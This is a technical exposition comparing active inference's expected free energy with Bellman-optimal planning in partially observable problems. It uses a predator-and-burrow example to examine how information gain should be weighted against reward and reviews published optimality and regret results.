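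For an animal, this is at least a hypothesis about where preferences come from. It is less useful to a designer who has to write them down, and in the T-maze simulations Friston and colleagues set the preferences for rewards and punishments by hand. Millidge and colleagues add that the steady-state argument derives expected free energy as a special case of a Gibbs free energy, and that minimising the Gibbs free energy would then need its own justification.

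They direct their main objection at a simpler argument that is common in the literature. According to that argument, an agent minimises free energy in everything it does, so the only consistent belief it can have about its own plans is that they will minimise free energy in the future. The conclusion supports expected free energy only if G is the right measure of future free energy. Millidge and colleagues say that a more natural measure, which they call the free energy of the future, is

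$$\text{FEF}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s \mid \pi)}\big[\ln Q(s \mid o) - \ln \tilde{P}(o,s)\big].$$

It differs from G only in using the belief after the observation where G uses the belief before it. G equals this quantity minus the expected information gain, so Millidge and colleagues conclude that the drive to explore is present in expected free energy "by construction". In the predator's first look, the 0.368 nats are complexity that raises free energy when the predator updates its belief after a report, but they lower G when it plans, making the look more attractive.

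Their further claim, that the free energy of the future actively discourages exploration, depends on how the modeller expresses preferences. If preferences are about states and the predator is indifferent, a look scores 0.325 + 0.368 = 0.693 and a wait with a blank observation scores 0, so the formula does discourage looking. With the outcome preferences P̃(o)Q(s | o, π) and exact inference, the information terms cancel and the formula reduces to minus the expected log preference. An agent that minimised this over contingent plans would maximise reward alone, and in the prey problem it would look.

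Millidge and colleagues propose replacing G with the free energy of the expected future, which is the divergence of the agent's predictions from its preferences over states and observations together. Its information term is the same as in G, but it also rewards observations that remain unpredictable when the state is known. For the predator's first look, these two rewards are 0.368 and 0.325, or 0.693 in total. If the report were no better than a coin toss, they would be 0 and 0.693, which gives the same total. The proposal has a clearer derivation than G, but in this problem it scores a useful report no higher than noise.

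In later work, summarised in Millidge's thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), the same group separates objectives that maximise evidence for a preferred model from objectives that minimise a divergence. They argue that only an agent with a divergence objective will explore in order to maximise information. A more recent derivation shows, however, that a divergence is not enough by itself.

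Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, treats perception and action as one problem of minimising a divergence, without using expected free energy. Kenny assumes that the agent models the world as a hidden Markov model, in which unseen states follow one another at random and produce observations. Kenny also examines the expected value of variational free energy over future observations. Turning this expectation into risk over states plus ambiguity requires the approximation Q(s | o) ≈ Q(s), which amounts to assuming that observations will not change the agent's belief. Turning it into preference plus information requires a second approximation, P(s, o) ≈ Q(s | o)P(o). If both held exactly, states and observations would be independent and the information gain would be zero.

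Without either approximation, the expected value is the risk over states plus the entropy of the predicted observations. In the prey problem, that entropy makes looking less attractive than waiting with a blank observation. Kenny prefers to minimise the divergence without the entropy term, and uses an inequality that contains information gain to argue that this will tend to encourage exploration. But the divergence then reduces to the risk over states, which does not depend on the accuracy of future observations, so a perfect look and a useless one score the same for a given prediction about where the prey will be.

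In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) try to recover the information term by changing the agent's model. They add a distribution for preferences and three "epistemic priors", which favour plans that leave many states possible, states that produce predictable observations, and observations that are informative about unknown parameters. They also assume that the agent's beliefs factorise so that observations depend on the plan only through the states it leads to. Minimising ordinary variational free energy in this enlarged model then gives the expected free energy of the plans plus a complexity term, which measures how far the agent's beliefs depart from its original model.

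The result lets a planner use variational inference methods, and Nuijten and colleagues regard it as bringing planning under the same principle as perception and learning. It does not explain why an agent should have these priors. Unlike ordinary priors, which are fixed before inference begins, these are functions of the beliefs that the agent is trying to find. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025), which presents an earlier version of the construction, describes the result as a self-consistent optimisation problem. Nuijten and colleagues choose the priors so that, together with the preferences, they add the risk, ambiguity and novelty terms of expected free energy to the variational free energy. The modeller has therefore put in the interest in information, as in the formula that Millidge and colleagues criticised.

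Millidge and colleagues suspect that a principled account of exploration would have to connect the time steps, so that the agent gathers information now to earn more reward later. When the state is hidden, Bellman's equation over beliefs already does this.

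## Setting the exchange rate between information and reward

The previous section used an exchange rate of one nat per unit of reward. The prey problem doesn't require this rate, and changing it can change whether the predator strikes or keeps looking.

### Why the size of the rewards matters

Multiplying every reward and penalty by the same positive number does not change the behaviour of an agent that maximises reward alone, because the expected total of every plan changes by the same factor and the best plan stays the same. It may change the behaviour of an agent that also values information, because the rewards grow or shrink while the amount of information, measured in nats, stays the same.

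Suppose the predator is 90% sure of the burrow and can look once more before it strikes. The table gives its scores with the original payoffs and with every payoff divided by 100.

| Payoffs | Action | Reward only | Reward plus information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Strike | 8 | 8 |
| Original | Look, then strike | 7 | 7.15 |
| Divided by 100 | Strike | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Divided by 100 | Look, then strike | 0.07 | 0.216 |

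The reward-only predator strikes in both cases. The predator that also values information strikes with the original payoffs but looks again with the smaller ones, because the look still provides 0.146 nats and now has a penalty of only 0.01. Its choice switches when the payoffs fall below about 15% of their original size.

With no deadline and at the original scale, the information-valuing predator behaves like the reward-only one and strikes when reports for one burrow lead by two. At the reduced scale, it waits for a lead of three, which takes about 3.7 looks on average instead of 2.4. In the original units, its expected reward falls from 7.32 to 6.23.

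Wei expresses the exchange rate through the agent's preferences. If the preferred distribution over outcomes is P̃(o) ∝ exp(λR(o)), the score for an action is proportional to

$$\sum_s b(s)R(s,a) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,IG(b,a),$$

where IG is the information gain. The weight on information is therefore 1/λ. Dividing the payoffs by 100 has the same effect as setting λ to 0.01, which gives information a weight of 100. As λ grows, the agent comes closer to maximising reward alone. Da Costa and colleagues call the corresponding parameter in their model an inverse temperature, and interpret it as how motivated the agent is to reach rewarding states.

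Many models contain a second temperature, which controls how randomly the agent chooses among actions once it has scored them. *Implementation of reinforcement learning in chemical reaction networks* (2026), which models an organism steering towards light, uses a separate parameter for each. One sets the weight of information gain in the scores. The other sets only how strongly the organism favours higher-scoring actions, so making its choices less random doesn't reduce the weight it gives to information.

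### Distraction by irrelevant information

Suppose a fair coin lies hidden near the burrows. The predator can inspect it for the same penalty as a look and see for certain which side is up, but the coin has nothing to do with the prey. A reward-only planner never inspects it, because the result cannot improve a strike.

The next table compares the options for an information-valuing predator that starts at even odds and can make one inspection before it strikes.

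| Plan | Original payoffs | Payoffs divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Strike at once | 0 | 0 |
| Look for the prey, then strike | 7.37 | 0.438 |
| Inspect the coin, then strike | −0.31 | 0.683 |

At the reduced scale, the predator prefers the coin because it provides 0.693 nats, compared with 0.368 for the look, and the look's contribution to the hunt has shrunk to 0.08. After inspecting the coin, the predator has to guess where to strike.

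If the agent can make unlimited inspections, it will inspect the coin and look for the prey, so the coin wastes only one step. But with a hundred such coins, it would inspect them all before striking and incur a total penalty of 1, when the prey is worth only 0.1.

The problem arises when information outweighs the reward at stake in the task. *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* similarly describes how epistemic value dominates the choice of action when the available actions offer little instrumental value. According to Wei, to avoid the problem, an agent meant to behave Bayes-optimally needs preferences under which its cumulative reward outweighs its cumulative information.

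### The claim that the weight must be 1

Cooper and Velasquez argue that active inference would free designers of ρPOMDPs from having to tune the weight on information gain for each task. In their view, expected free energy puts preferences and information in the same units, so the weight must be exactly 1 when both are in nats.

Their argument rests on the equivalence described in the previous section, which they prove by reversing the sign of expected free energy. With an explicit weight w, the value of an observation that has penalty c and information gain I(b) is

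$$V(\text{observe},b) = -c + w\,I(b) + \mathbb{E}_o\big[\max_a V(a,b^o)\big].$$

The proof is correct, but it would also hold if both methods used any other value of w. The ρPOMDP takes its weight from expected free energy, and the proof does not show that this weight has to be 1.

The argument from common units holds only if reward is a log probability. Cooper and Velasquez instead put ordinary reward matrices into the formula to avoid calibrating preferences, which they describe as a source of hidden tuning in earlier work. But choosing the units of the reward matrix then becomes a form of tuning. Both versions of the prey problem above have a weight of 1 in nats, yet the agent strikes in one and looks again in the other.

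They extend the equivalence to problems in which the agent also moves around, as long as neither moving nor observing changes the hidden state. This includes medical scans but excludes biopsies and hunts in which the prey moves.

### A threshold for looking

Cooper and Velasquez also derive a condition for when an agent will look. They consider two equally likely states and one available observation with accuracy p. A correct final choice earns R⁺ and a wrong one earns R⁻. An agent that can look once does so if its weight is above

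$$w_{\text{thresh}} = \frac{c - (p-\tfrac12)(R^+-R^-)}{I_{\max}},$$

where I_max is the information gain from the look. The second term in the numerator is the improvement in the expected reward of the final choice. In the prey problem the threshold is (1 − 0.4 × 20)/0.368 = −19, so the predator looks even if it gives information no weight.

A negative value for this threshold means only that one look raises expected reward, which a reward-only planner would also recognise. They treat a weight of 1 as well calibrated when the threshold is far below zero, but a weight of 100 passes the same test, and the test does not show when the agent should stop looking. If the threshold is positive, looking lowers expected reward, and an agent whose weight exceeds the threshold will mistakenly look anyway.

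Two of their published thresholds also don't match their formula. For the tiger problem they report −5.04, but the formula gives (1 − 0.35 × 110)/0.270, or about −139, with the payoffs, accuracy and penalty they list. For their Testbed, a simple two-state task, they report +0.60, but the formula gives (0.1 − 0.25 × 2)/0.131, or −3.06. The Testbed error matters because they use the positive value to explain why their agent gathers too much information on that task.

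### What the experiments found

The main experiments compared agents that used the same belief updates and tree search but weighted information differently. One counted only reward, one gave information a weight of 1, and one used a weight tuned for each task. Another agent looked only one step ahead, and a final one ignored the reward of its last choice and so did no better than chance.

Besides the tiger problem and the Testbed, the tasks included the following:

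- Diagnosis: the agent identifies one of four conditions with two tests that are 80% accurate. Each test has a penalty of 1. A correct diagnosis earns 10 and a wrong one loses 50.
- Bandit: the agent can inspect four arms before pulling one. The best arm earns 10 and the others earn 1. Inspections are 80% accurate and have a penalty of 0.5.
- Tileworld: the agent looks for a target hidden on a grid, using scans that report with 80% accuracy which part of the grid contains it. The payoffs are the same as in Diagnosis.

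Each entry below gives the average reward, with the success rate in brackets.

| Task | Observations planned ahead | Reward only | Weight 1 | Tuned weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 6 | 5.15 (99.5%) | 5.23 (99.5%) | 5.19 (99.4%) |
| Diagnosis | 3 | −2.37 (89.2%) | −1.50 (97.1%) | −3.63 (99.3%) |
| Bandit | 2 | 5.65 (69.6%) | 6.27 (87.3%) | 3.78 (99.8%) |
| Tileworld, 6 × 6 | 2 | −21.47 (73.7%) | −21.13 (72.8%) | −24.31 (98.4%) |
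| Testbed | 4 | 0.49 (90.5%) | 0.39 (97.1%) | −0.40 (99.9%) |

A weight of 1 did clearly better than reward alone on Diagnosis and Bandit, where the agent had to choose among several observations. It made almost no difference on the tiger problem, which has only one kind of observation.

The comparison with tuned weights is less informative. Cooper and Velasquez say the tuned weights, which ranged from 20 to 100, were the ones that maximised success, and then criticise the resulting agents for losing reward. In their own sweep, the weight that maximised reward was 0.5 or 1 on each of these tasks, so a designer who tuned for reward would have found a weight close to theirs.

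They also compared their agent with POMCP, a planner that estimates values by simulating possible futures. On Diagnosis, POMCP succeeded 73.1% of the time, against 96.6% for the weight-1 agent in the same comparison. POMCP picked tests at random in its simulations, so part of the gap comes from its poor search.

The most striking difference came on an 8 × 8 Tileworld, where the reward-only planner succeeded in 2.5% of episodes and the weight-1 agent in 66.5%. The agent tuned for success reached 98.0%. The reward-only planner did poorly because it didn't look far enough ahead. An immediate guess among 64 squares has an expected reward of −49.06, compared with −49.60 for two scans followed by the best guess and −47.86 for four scans and a guess. Scanning therefore has a higher expected reward than guessing immediately only if the planner looks four scans ahead, and these planners looked two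 ahead.

The 66.5% is harder to explain. Two scans provide 0.385 nats, which raises their score to −49.21, still below the −49.06 for an immediate guess. According to the published equations, the weight-1 agent should guess too. If the program measured information in bits, two scans would add 0.556 and score −49.04, so the agent would start scanning. The choice between nats and bits would then determine whether the agent searches at all, although Cooper and Velasquez call it practically irrelevant. They also convert the weight in the wrong direction, since a weight of 1 per nat equals 0.693 per bit, not 1.44.

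The Testbed shows the effect of scale more directly. A correct choice earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. Each observation is 75% accurate and has a penalty of 0.1. Except for the accuracy, the task is the prey problem with payoffs divided by ten. The weight-1 agent earned less than the reward-only planner and made more observations, averaging 5.55 compared with 3.22.

These figures closely match policies that stop at a lead of three reports and a lead of two. If the payoffs are ten times as large and the weight stays at 1, the information-valuing agent's best policy is again to stop at a lead of two. Cooper and Velasquez attribute the over-exploration to the equal sizes of the reward and the penalty, but changing the units alone removes it.

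The best of the tested weights varied across larger tasks. In a version of the rock-collecting task with eight rocks, agents earned 11.75 when they pursued reward alone, 19.57 with a weight of 1 and 20.82 with a weight of 5. When the agents inspected eight components for faults, they earned the most by pursuing reward alone, although a weight of 1 raised diagnostic accuracy from 73.0% to 87.9%. With sixteen components, they earned the most with a weight of 5.

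Cooper and Velasquez also generated 100 random two-state problems and counted the standard weight of 1 as near-optimal if its reward was within 5%, or within 0.5, of the best. It was near-optimal in 9% of the problems for planners that looked one step ahead, 22% for two steps and 32% for three. They emphasise the increase, but even at three steps the weight was not near-optimal in about two thirds of the problems.

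The experiments support the narrower claim that adding a modest reward for information can help a planner that cannot look far enough ahead. A weight of 1 happened to work well with many of the payoffs tested.

### When the scale of preferences means something

A better defence of a fixed weight requires the designer to treat preferences as probabilities. In the original prey problem, the preferred distribution makes a catch e^20 times as likely as a miss. Dividing the payoffs by 100 reduces that ratio to e^0.2, or about 1.22, which means a 55% chance of a catch and a 45% chance of a miss. A predator with those preferences hardly cares whether it catches anything, so it makes sense that it would rather learn about a coin. On this view, rescaling the payoffs changes what the predator wants, not just the units.

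In *Active inference: demystified and compared*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) say that active inference has no parameter for weighting reward against intrinsic motivation. They add that the precision of the agent's priors, meaning how sharply they favour some outcomes over others, plays an analogous role. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) states more explicitly that the strength of an agent's preference for a goal is a degree of freedom that the designer generally has to set in advance.

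A designer would therefore need evidence for the probabilities. If a predator caught its prey in 90% of its strikes and those frequencies represented its preferences, a catch would be worth only ln 9, or 2.2 nats, more than a miss. If the penalty for looking were reduced in proportion, the predator would look again when its belief was 0.9. But a catch rate also depends on the predator's skill and how well the prey hides, so it is a doubtful measure of how much the predator wants to eat.

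*Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (Kouw, 2026) shows how much can depend on the agent's preferences and the weight it gives to information. The agent had to reach one of two goals in a grid, and a cue at the end of a side corridor showed which goal held the reward. The agent planned fixed sequences of six moves and gave information a weight of 1. Its preferred distribution assigned a probability of 0.998 to reward and 0.001 each to a loss and to no outcome. A step with no outcome therefore scored 6.9 nats below a step with a reward, as did a step with a loss, while the cue could provide at most 0.693 nats.

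The agent never visited the cue, and it reached the rewarding goal in 45% of trials. Kouw then changed the preferences so that a blind gamble scored worse than waiting. With the same weight, the agent visited the cue in all 200 trials and reached the rewarding goal in 199. Kouw concludes that the degree of loss aversion implicitly sets the balance between exploring and exploiting.

Supporters of active inference also defend curiosity that goes beyond the task. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues, 2019) includes both reward and information gain in the value of a plan. Its examples include a bird that flies to a vantage point to find its prey, and an agent that tries a risky option to learn how often it yields a reward. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022) goes further, calling curiosity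 as fundamental to intelligence as maximising reward.

This is a reasonable position if the aim is to model a curious animal, or to build a system whose future tasks are unknown, but it doesn't determine how curious the animal or system should be. When *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* fitted active inference to people's choices, it used separate coefficients to weight the parts of expected free energy and estimated those coefficients for each participant.

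### Choosing and checking a weight

A designer has to decide whether information matters apart from the reward in the model. If it doesn't, and the planner looks far enough ahead, the correct weight on information is zero. If the planner is short-sighted, a positive weight may still improve its behaviour, and the designer should choose the weight that earns the most reward, as with any other search setting.

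If information matters in its own right, the designer can set its weight by deciding how much reward a given amount of it is worth. Suppose it would be worth giving up 0.5 units of reward to learn the answer to a relevant yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The answer provides 0.693 nats, so the weight should be 0.5/0.693, or about 0.72 units of reward per nat. If the designer later rescales the reward, the weight has to change by the same factor.

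The designer should also specify what the information is about. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) counts only information about a chosen quantity that matters to the task. If that quantity is the prey's location, the irrelevant coin scores zero at any weight. The designer still has to set the weight, because the predator can still look for the prey too often.

If the hidden state stays fixed and there is no discounting, an exact planner with an information bonus gives up at most as much reward as the bonus's weight multiplied by the uncertainty that the reward-only policy leaves unresolved. This is because the planner gives up reward only for information that it values at least as highly, and that uncertainty is the most extra information it can gain compared with the reward-only policy.

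In the prey problem with no deadline, the reward-only predator strikes with 0.066 nats of uncertainty left. A weight of 1 on information can therefore reduce its expected reward by at most 0.066, and in fact does not reduce it. A weight of 100 could reduce it by up to 6.6, but actually reduces it by 1.08. If information about the coin also counts, the reward-only policy leaves another 0.693 nats unresolved, so the limit rises more than tenfold.

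*Curiosity is Knowledge* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) says an agent is curious enough if, at each step, its weight on information gain is at least the smallest available ratio of expected regret to information gain. Regret measures how far an outcome falls short of the desired one. Together with other assumptions, this condition guarantees that the agent's belief converges on the truth and that its total regret stays within a bound. A larger weight loosens that bound and lengthens the guaranteed learning time.

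The condition can require a higher curiosity weight than a task needs. If the penalty of 1 counts as the regret for a look, the ratio of regret to expected information gain is 1/0.368 = 2.7 at even odds and 1/0.146 = 6.8 at a belief of 0.9. A reward-only predator with no deadline looks in both cases with a curiosity weight of zero, because it expects to recover the penalty when it strikes.

A single weight may not suit even closely related tasks. In *Pragmatic Curiosity*, the best fixed weight was 0.1 for locating the source of a hazard, 0 for sending help where errors had unequal consequences, and 5 for deciding which sources to repair. The paper therefore proposes an adaptive weight that rises with the typical ratio of regret to information among the available measurements and falls as the remaining uncertainty shrinks. Over the settings tested, this weight came within 5% of the best result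 44% of the time, compared with 20% for fixed weights. Until it reaches a preset limit, it also adjusts to the units of reward, because dividing every regret by 100 divides the ratio by 100.

Kouw instead sets a minimum amount of information and solves for the weight that achieves it. If the agent would gather enough anyway, the weight is zero. In the main grid experiment no plan could reach the minimum, so the weight rose to its programmed cap of 1,000. The agent visited the cue in every trial but reached the rewarding goal in only 84%, because it sometimes lingered in the corridor afterwards. The designer no longer has to choose the weight, but has to choose the minimum carefully.

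Another option is to infer preferences from behaviour. *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (2021) learns how likely an expert is to reach each observation next from the current one, and uses those probabilities as the agent's preferences. The data then set the scale of the preferences, but that scale reflects how consistently the expert acted as well as what the expert wanted.

However the weight was chosen, the designer can test it by running the agent with several weights, including zero, and recording reward separately from information. Multiplying the payoffs and the weight by ten should leave behaviour unchanged, and if it doesn't, some other setting depends on the units. Adding a coin whose outcome has no bearing on reward will show whether the agent is distracted by useless information. The designer should also give the reward-only planner a longer horizon, because if the bonus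 then stops helping, it was only compensating for the short horizon.

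## Proving when the two approaches choose the same actions

An agent that gives information very little weight should behave almost like one that pursues reward alone. Da Costa and colleagues formalised this expectation in a 2020 preprint, published in 2023, by proving when active inference chooses Bellman-optimal actions. The conditions depend on whether the agent plans a fixed sequence of actions or a response to each outcome.

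### The limit of extreme preferences

Da Costa and colleagues give each state a preferred probability that rises with its reward:

$$C_\lambda(s) = \frac{\exp[\lambda R(s)]}{\sum_{s'} \exp[\lambda R(s')]}.$$

Here λ is the inverse temperature from the previous section. If two states have rewards of 10 and 9, the better one has a preferred probability of 0.73 when λ is 1 and 0.99995 when λ is 10. As λ grows without limit, all the probability moves to the states with the highest reward.

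When the agent can see every state, there is no ambiguity, and the expected free energy of a fixed action sequence is the divergence of the predicted states from the preferred ones. Written out, this is

$$G = -\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\text{total reward}] - H[\text{future states}] + \text{constant}.$$

For large λ the reward term dominates, so the sequence with the lowest G also has the highest expected reward. The entropy term only matters between sequences with equal expected reward. In a finite problem, a finite λ is enough. If the best sequences beat all the others by at least Δ in expected reward, and the entropies differ by at most h, then any λ above h/Δ works.

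The theorems take the limit of the agent's choices, not of its preferences. If a designer set the preferences to their limiting values, any plan with some chance of missing the best states would have an infinite score. In the prey problem every strike might miss, so the predator could not rank its plans.

### One decision and many decisions

The standard scheme gives each action sequence a weight of exp(−G), adds the weights of sequences that begin with the same action, and picks the action with the largest sum. With one decision left, each sequence is a single action, so in the limit the scheme picks the action with the highest expected reward, as backward induction does at its last step. This proves that standard active inference is Bellman optimal for a horizon of one.

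Da Costa and colleagues explain that the proof fails for longer horizons because the scheme counts future courses of action that the agent would not choose once it saw the next state. In the limit, the most rewarding sequence outweighs all the less rewarding ones, so counting the others no longer matters, but a fixed sequence still cannot react to what happens.

Suppose the predator can always see its prey, which is now in long grass. If the predator flushes it out, the prey runs in full view into the left or right burrow with equal probability, and a strike then earns the usual 10 or −10. The predator can instead take an insect worth 6. "Flush, then strike left" has an expected reward of 0, so under the standard scheme the predator takes the insect. A predator that plans to strike wherever the prey runs expects 10 from flushing.

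If the agent knows the state and the outcome of every action is certain, it has nothing to react to. The best fixed sequence of actions is then as good as the best policy, and the standard scheme picks an optimal first action at any horizon. Across all problems, the scheme is guaranteed to be optimal only when the horizon is one decision, though in some problems it is optimal at longer horizons.

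The recursive scheme is Bellman optimal for any finite horizon in the same limit, and the proof is by induction. Da Costa and colleagues use a version in which the agent expects to take only the best-scoring actions later, whereas sophisticated inference averages over later actions, weighted by their probabilities.

1. With one decision left, the recursive and standard schemes are the same, so the agent chooses an optimal action.
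2. Suppose the agent chooses optimally whenever it has t − 1 decisions left. With t left, it can then predict its own later choices correctly for every state it might reach.
3. The score of each first action is then minus λ times the expected total reward under optimal later choices, minus an entropy term. For large λ the agent picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

These steps match backward induction exactly, and every Bellman-optimal policy satisfies backward induction.

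### Hidden states and ties

When states are hidden, Da Costa and colleagues prove that the fixed sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward of any fixed sequence. This guarantee is modest in the prey problem, because the best fixed sequence is to strike at once, which has an expected reward of 0.

They also state, without a separate proof, that the recursive scheme maximises reward when states are hidden. This follows because, over T steps with n states and m possible observations, the non-reward parts of two contingent plans' scores differ by at most T(ln n + ln m). Divided by λ, this difference shrinks to zero as λ grows. A finite problem has finitely many contingent plans, so for a large enough λ a plan with the highest expected reward ranks first.

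All these results assume that the agent knows how its actions change the world and computes its beliefs exactly. Da Costa and colleagues point out that the published version of sophisticated inference generally uses approximate beliefs, so its reward depends on how accurate those beliefs are. They still expect it to "vastly outperform" the standard scheme in most tasks where the goal is reward. The theorems don't establish the size of any advantage, and there is no advantage in problems where the agent has nothing to react to.

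When several plans earn the same reward, the remaining terms break the tie. If the agent can see the states, it chooses the plan with the highest entropy over future states, which Da Costa and colleagues describe as keeping options open. But entropy also rises when the agent has less control. Suppose one path leads a predator to a particular den, and an equally good slippery slope drops it into one of four dens at random. The predator would choose the slope because its entropy is higher by ln 4, or 1.386 nats, even though the predator can't control which den it lands in.

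With hidden states, the tie-breaker is the entropy of future states minus the ambiguity of the observations. It does not always make observations as informative as possible, although Da Costa and colleagues say it does. For example, if looking and waiting carried no penalty, the fixed sequences "look, then strike left" and "wait, then strike left" would both have an expected reward of 0, and the tie-breaker would select waiting because its blank observation has no ambiguity.

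### Wei's comparison with the Bayes-optimal policy

Wei does not take the preferences to a limit. The 2024 analysis takes the standard form of active inference as given and asks how much reward it loses compared with the Bayes-optimal policy. It rewrites expected free energy as a belief MDP whose value function satisfies

$$V^{EFE}(b) = \max_a \big[\rho(b,a) + IG(b,a) + \gamma V^{EFE}(b^{a})\big].$$

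Because b^a is the open-loop belief, this is an open-loop model with a bonus for information. Wei compares three agents, all of which update their real beliefs after each observation.

| Agent | Reward used in planning | Future observations in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | Task reward | Included |
| Open-loop | Task reward | Ignored |
| Expected free energy | Task reward plus information gain | Ignored |

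How the modeller represents future states also matters. Wei shows that if the planner uses a joint distribution over whole paths of hidden states and picks the best later action in each state, the recursion becomes the QMDP approximation, and the predator waits indefinitely. A fixed sequence of actions avoids this mistake because its later actions cannot depend on the hidden state.

The main theorem bounds each agent's regret, meaning how much less total discounted reward it earns than the Bayes-optimal policy:

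$$\text{Regret}_{open} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{(C+1)\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,I,$$

$$\text{Regret}_{EFE} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{(C+1)\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,I - \frac{C+1}{1-\gamma}\,I.$$

I is the average information gain per step under the Bayes-optimal policy, and R_max is the largest possible size of a single reward. C limits how much more often the other agents reach any combination of belief and action than the Bayes-optimal agent does. ε measures how poor the Bayes-optimal actions are according to the open-loop agent's own values. The bound for expected free energy is lower by (C + 1)I/(1 − γ), and Wei concludes that the information bonus closes part of the gap.

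The theorem rests on three main assumptions. First, the reward gained from an observation must, on average, be at least as large as the resulting drop in the information left to gain. Second, the Bayes-optimal actions must look no worse under the values of expected free energy than under those of the open-loop agent. This already assumes part of the advantage of expected free energy that is being tested. Third, every step must have an information gain of at least 2 nats.

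### Testing the regret bounds

An agent with a smaller upper bound on its regret can still have more regret. For example, an agent that can lose at most 18 may lose 10, while one that can lose at most 20 may lose nothing.

These bounds are also very loose. With rewards between −10 and 10, γ = 0.95, C = 1 and I = 2, the main term is 15,200 and the reduction for expected free energy is 80, but no two policies in such a problem can differ in value by more than 400. In general, the open-loop bound exceeds the largest possible regret whenever γ is above one third, because C is never below 1 and the theorem requires I to be at least 2.

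Few simple problems meet the requirement of 2 nats. An observation cannot provide more information than the logarithm of the number of states or of the number of possible observations. Since e² is about 7.39, there must be at least eight of each. The prey problem has only two burrows, so even a perfect look provides at most 0.693 nats. If the hidden state never changes, the requirement becomes harder to meet with each step, because the total information cannot exceed the initial entropy. Ten steps would need at least e²⁰ states, or about 485 million, and the requirement could not be met over an unlimited number of steps.

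Wei introduces the requirement partly for mathematical convenience, because it lets the proof replace √(2 × information gain) with the information gain. Wei also argues that the requirement makes the setting harder than usual, since in many problems the uncertainty soon disappears and all three agents behave alike. The prey problem is a counterexample, because with no deadline the Bayes-optimal predator earns 7.32 while the other two strike at once and earn 0, although there is less than one nat to learn.

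The agent with the information bonus can also do worse than the open-loop agent. Suppose the predator is 90% sure of the burrow, has no deadline, and has its rewards divided by 100. The open-loop predator strikes, for an expected reward of 0.080. The predator that uses expected free energy keeps looking until reports for one burrow lead by three, and its expected reward is 0.072. The Bayes-optimal policy gets 0.083. This case is outside the theorem's assumptions, but it shows that the bonus does not guarantee an improvement in general.

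The regret bound for expected free energy can be wrong even when the assumptions hold. Suppose the hidden state is redrawn at each step from eight equally likely possibilities, and the agent always observes it exactly and has no preference among the eight observations. The information gain is ln 8, or 2.08 nats, at every step. Every policy earns the same reward, so the regret is zero. But if γ is 0.2, the bound is −2.5, and regret cannot be negative.

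The error arises because the proof subtracts the information bonus from the largest possible benefit of observing. Here the observations have no benefit, so the bonus creates a difference instead of cancelling one. This step requires rewards that are large enough relative to the information, but the theorem omits this condition.

Despite these objections, Wei is right that a bonus can make a fixed-sequence planner act as if it accounted for the value of observations. In the original prey problem with no deadline, any weight on information between about 7 and 48 makes the fixed-sequence predator look until reports lead by two and then strike, as the Bayes-optimal predator does. The lower limit is 1/0.146, above which a look is worth taking at a belief of 0.9. The upper limit is 1/0.021, below which a look is no longer worth taking at a belief of 0.988. The standard weight of 1 is well below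 this range.

### Why the recursive form is different

If the information bonus is removed and the agent expects to choose the best later actions, sophisticated inference solves exactly the Bayes-optimal planning problem. Wei therefore argues that this recursive form can no longer be considered an approximation to the Bayes-optimal policy, because the bonus moves it away from a solution it would otherwise reach.

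In the earlier comparison of four agents on the prey problem, the bonus brought the fixed-sequence planner's score for looking slightly closer to the correct value of 7, but raised the contingent planner's score above 7.

The contingent planner chose to look with or without the bonus. Wei addresses the bonus's purpose, and Da Costa and colleagues show that its effect on behaviour disappears in the limit where reward dominates.

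### Which objectives allow a Bellman recursion

Both forms of expected free energy therefore have a Bellman-type equation, even though Friston and colleagues presented functionals of beliefs as a replacement for value functions. In *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026) ask what an objective needs for such a recursion to work. They separate the process that generates histories, the return that scores each history, and the rule that combines uncertain returns into one number. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the return is a sum of rewards and the rule takes its expected value.

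They give three conditions:

- **Dynamics.** The agent can summarise its history in a form that it can update step by step and that is enough to predict what happens next.
- **Return.** The total return breaks up into contributions from each step, joined by an operation such as addition. Each contribution depends on the past only through a summary that the agent can update.
- **Aggregation.** Combining uncertain returns in stages gives the same result as combining them all at once, and a contribution that is already certain can be taken outside the calculation in a consistent way.

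Together these conditions give a recursion for the value of any policy that uses the combined summary. If better outcomes also never lower the overall score, and a best policy exists, the optimal value satisfies a recursion too.

A predator that remembers only its latest report fails the dynamics condition, because earlier reports also help locate the prey. Adding the belief to the state solves this. Rosas and colleagues note that the full history would always satisfy the condition, so the practical question is whether a shorter summary would also satisfy it. If the rules change with time, the agent also needs a clock.

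For example, the return condition fails if a catch counts only when the predator has already had a drink and the state doesn't record whether it has. Adding this yes-or-no record to the state restores the recursion. Rosas and colleagues give the example of reward machines, which do this more generally by adding a record of progress through a task.

The aggregation condition excludes some ways of treating risk, such as judging a plan by the average of its worst half of outcomes. Suppose a fair coin leads to one of two branches, and a second fair coin decides between 0 and 10 in one branch and between 4 and 6 in the other. Across all four outcomes, the worst half is 0 and 4, so the plan scores 2. If the agent works in stages, it scores the branches at 0 and 4 and then keeps only the worse branch, so the plan scores 0.

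Rosas and colleagues show that one can rewrite this criterion as an ordinary average by giving more probability to the bad outcomes. In the coin example, 0 and 4 would each have probability one half. But the new probabilities depend on which outcomes are worst, so the planner cannot fix them before evaluating the plan.

Taking the geometric mean in stages gives the same result as taking it all at once, but adding a guaranteed reward to every outcome does not raise the mean by the same amount. For example, the geometric mean of 1 and 9 is 3, but if both outcomes rise by 7, it becomes about 11.3 instead of 10. A planner can still compute values recursively by including the reward collected so far in the state and averaging the logarithm of the final total.

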